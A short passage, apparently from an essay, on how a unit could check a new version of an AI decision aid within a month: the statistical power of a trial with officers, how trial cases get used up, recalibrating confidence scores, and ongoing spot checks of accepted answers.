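Revalidation is harder to fit into the month. Suppose 5% of the unit's finished answers were wrong with the old version. The unit would need about 340 independent judgements with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 10%. Twelve officers with 25 cases each produce 300, and these aren't independent, because a careless officer will be careless on many cases. The trial could reveal an obvious problem, such as officers reading 0.8 as "safe to accept", but it couldn't show that the team was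 as good as before.

The trial with officers also uses up cases faster than recalibration does. The unit can put the same questions to every new model version if it keeps the answers secret, but an officer who has worked through a case will remember it, so each trial needs new cases or new officers. Repeating the trial every month would take 300 new cases each time, while recalibrating would take only a few replacements.

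The unit couldn't learn within a month what habits its officers will settle into, since people may need much longer than two weeks to learn where the new version goes wrong. It also couldn't test predictions whose outcomes come after the month ends, or how the aid will perform once an enemy adapts to it. By day 30 the unit could reasonably install the new version, with a recalibrated score for bridge questions if the test supported one and no score for river crossings. Its officers would still have to check a random sample of accepted answers each week, and the trial with people might be unfinished when the vendor released the next version.
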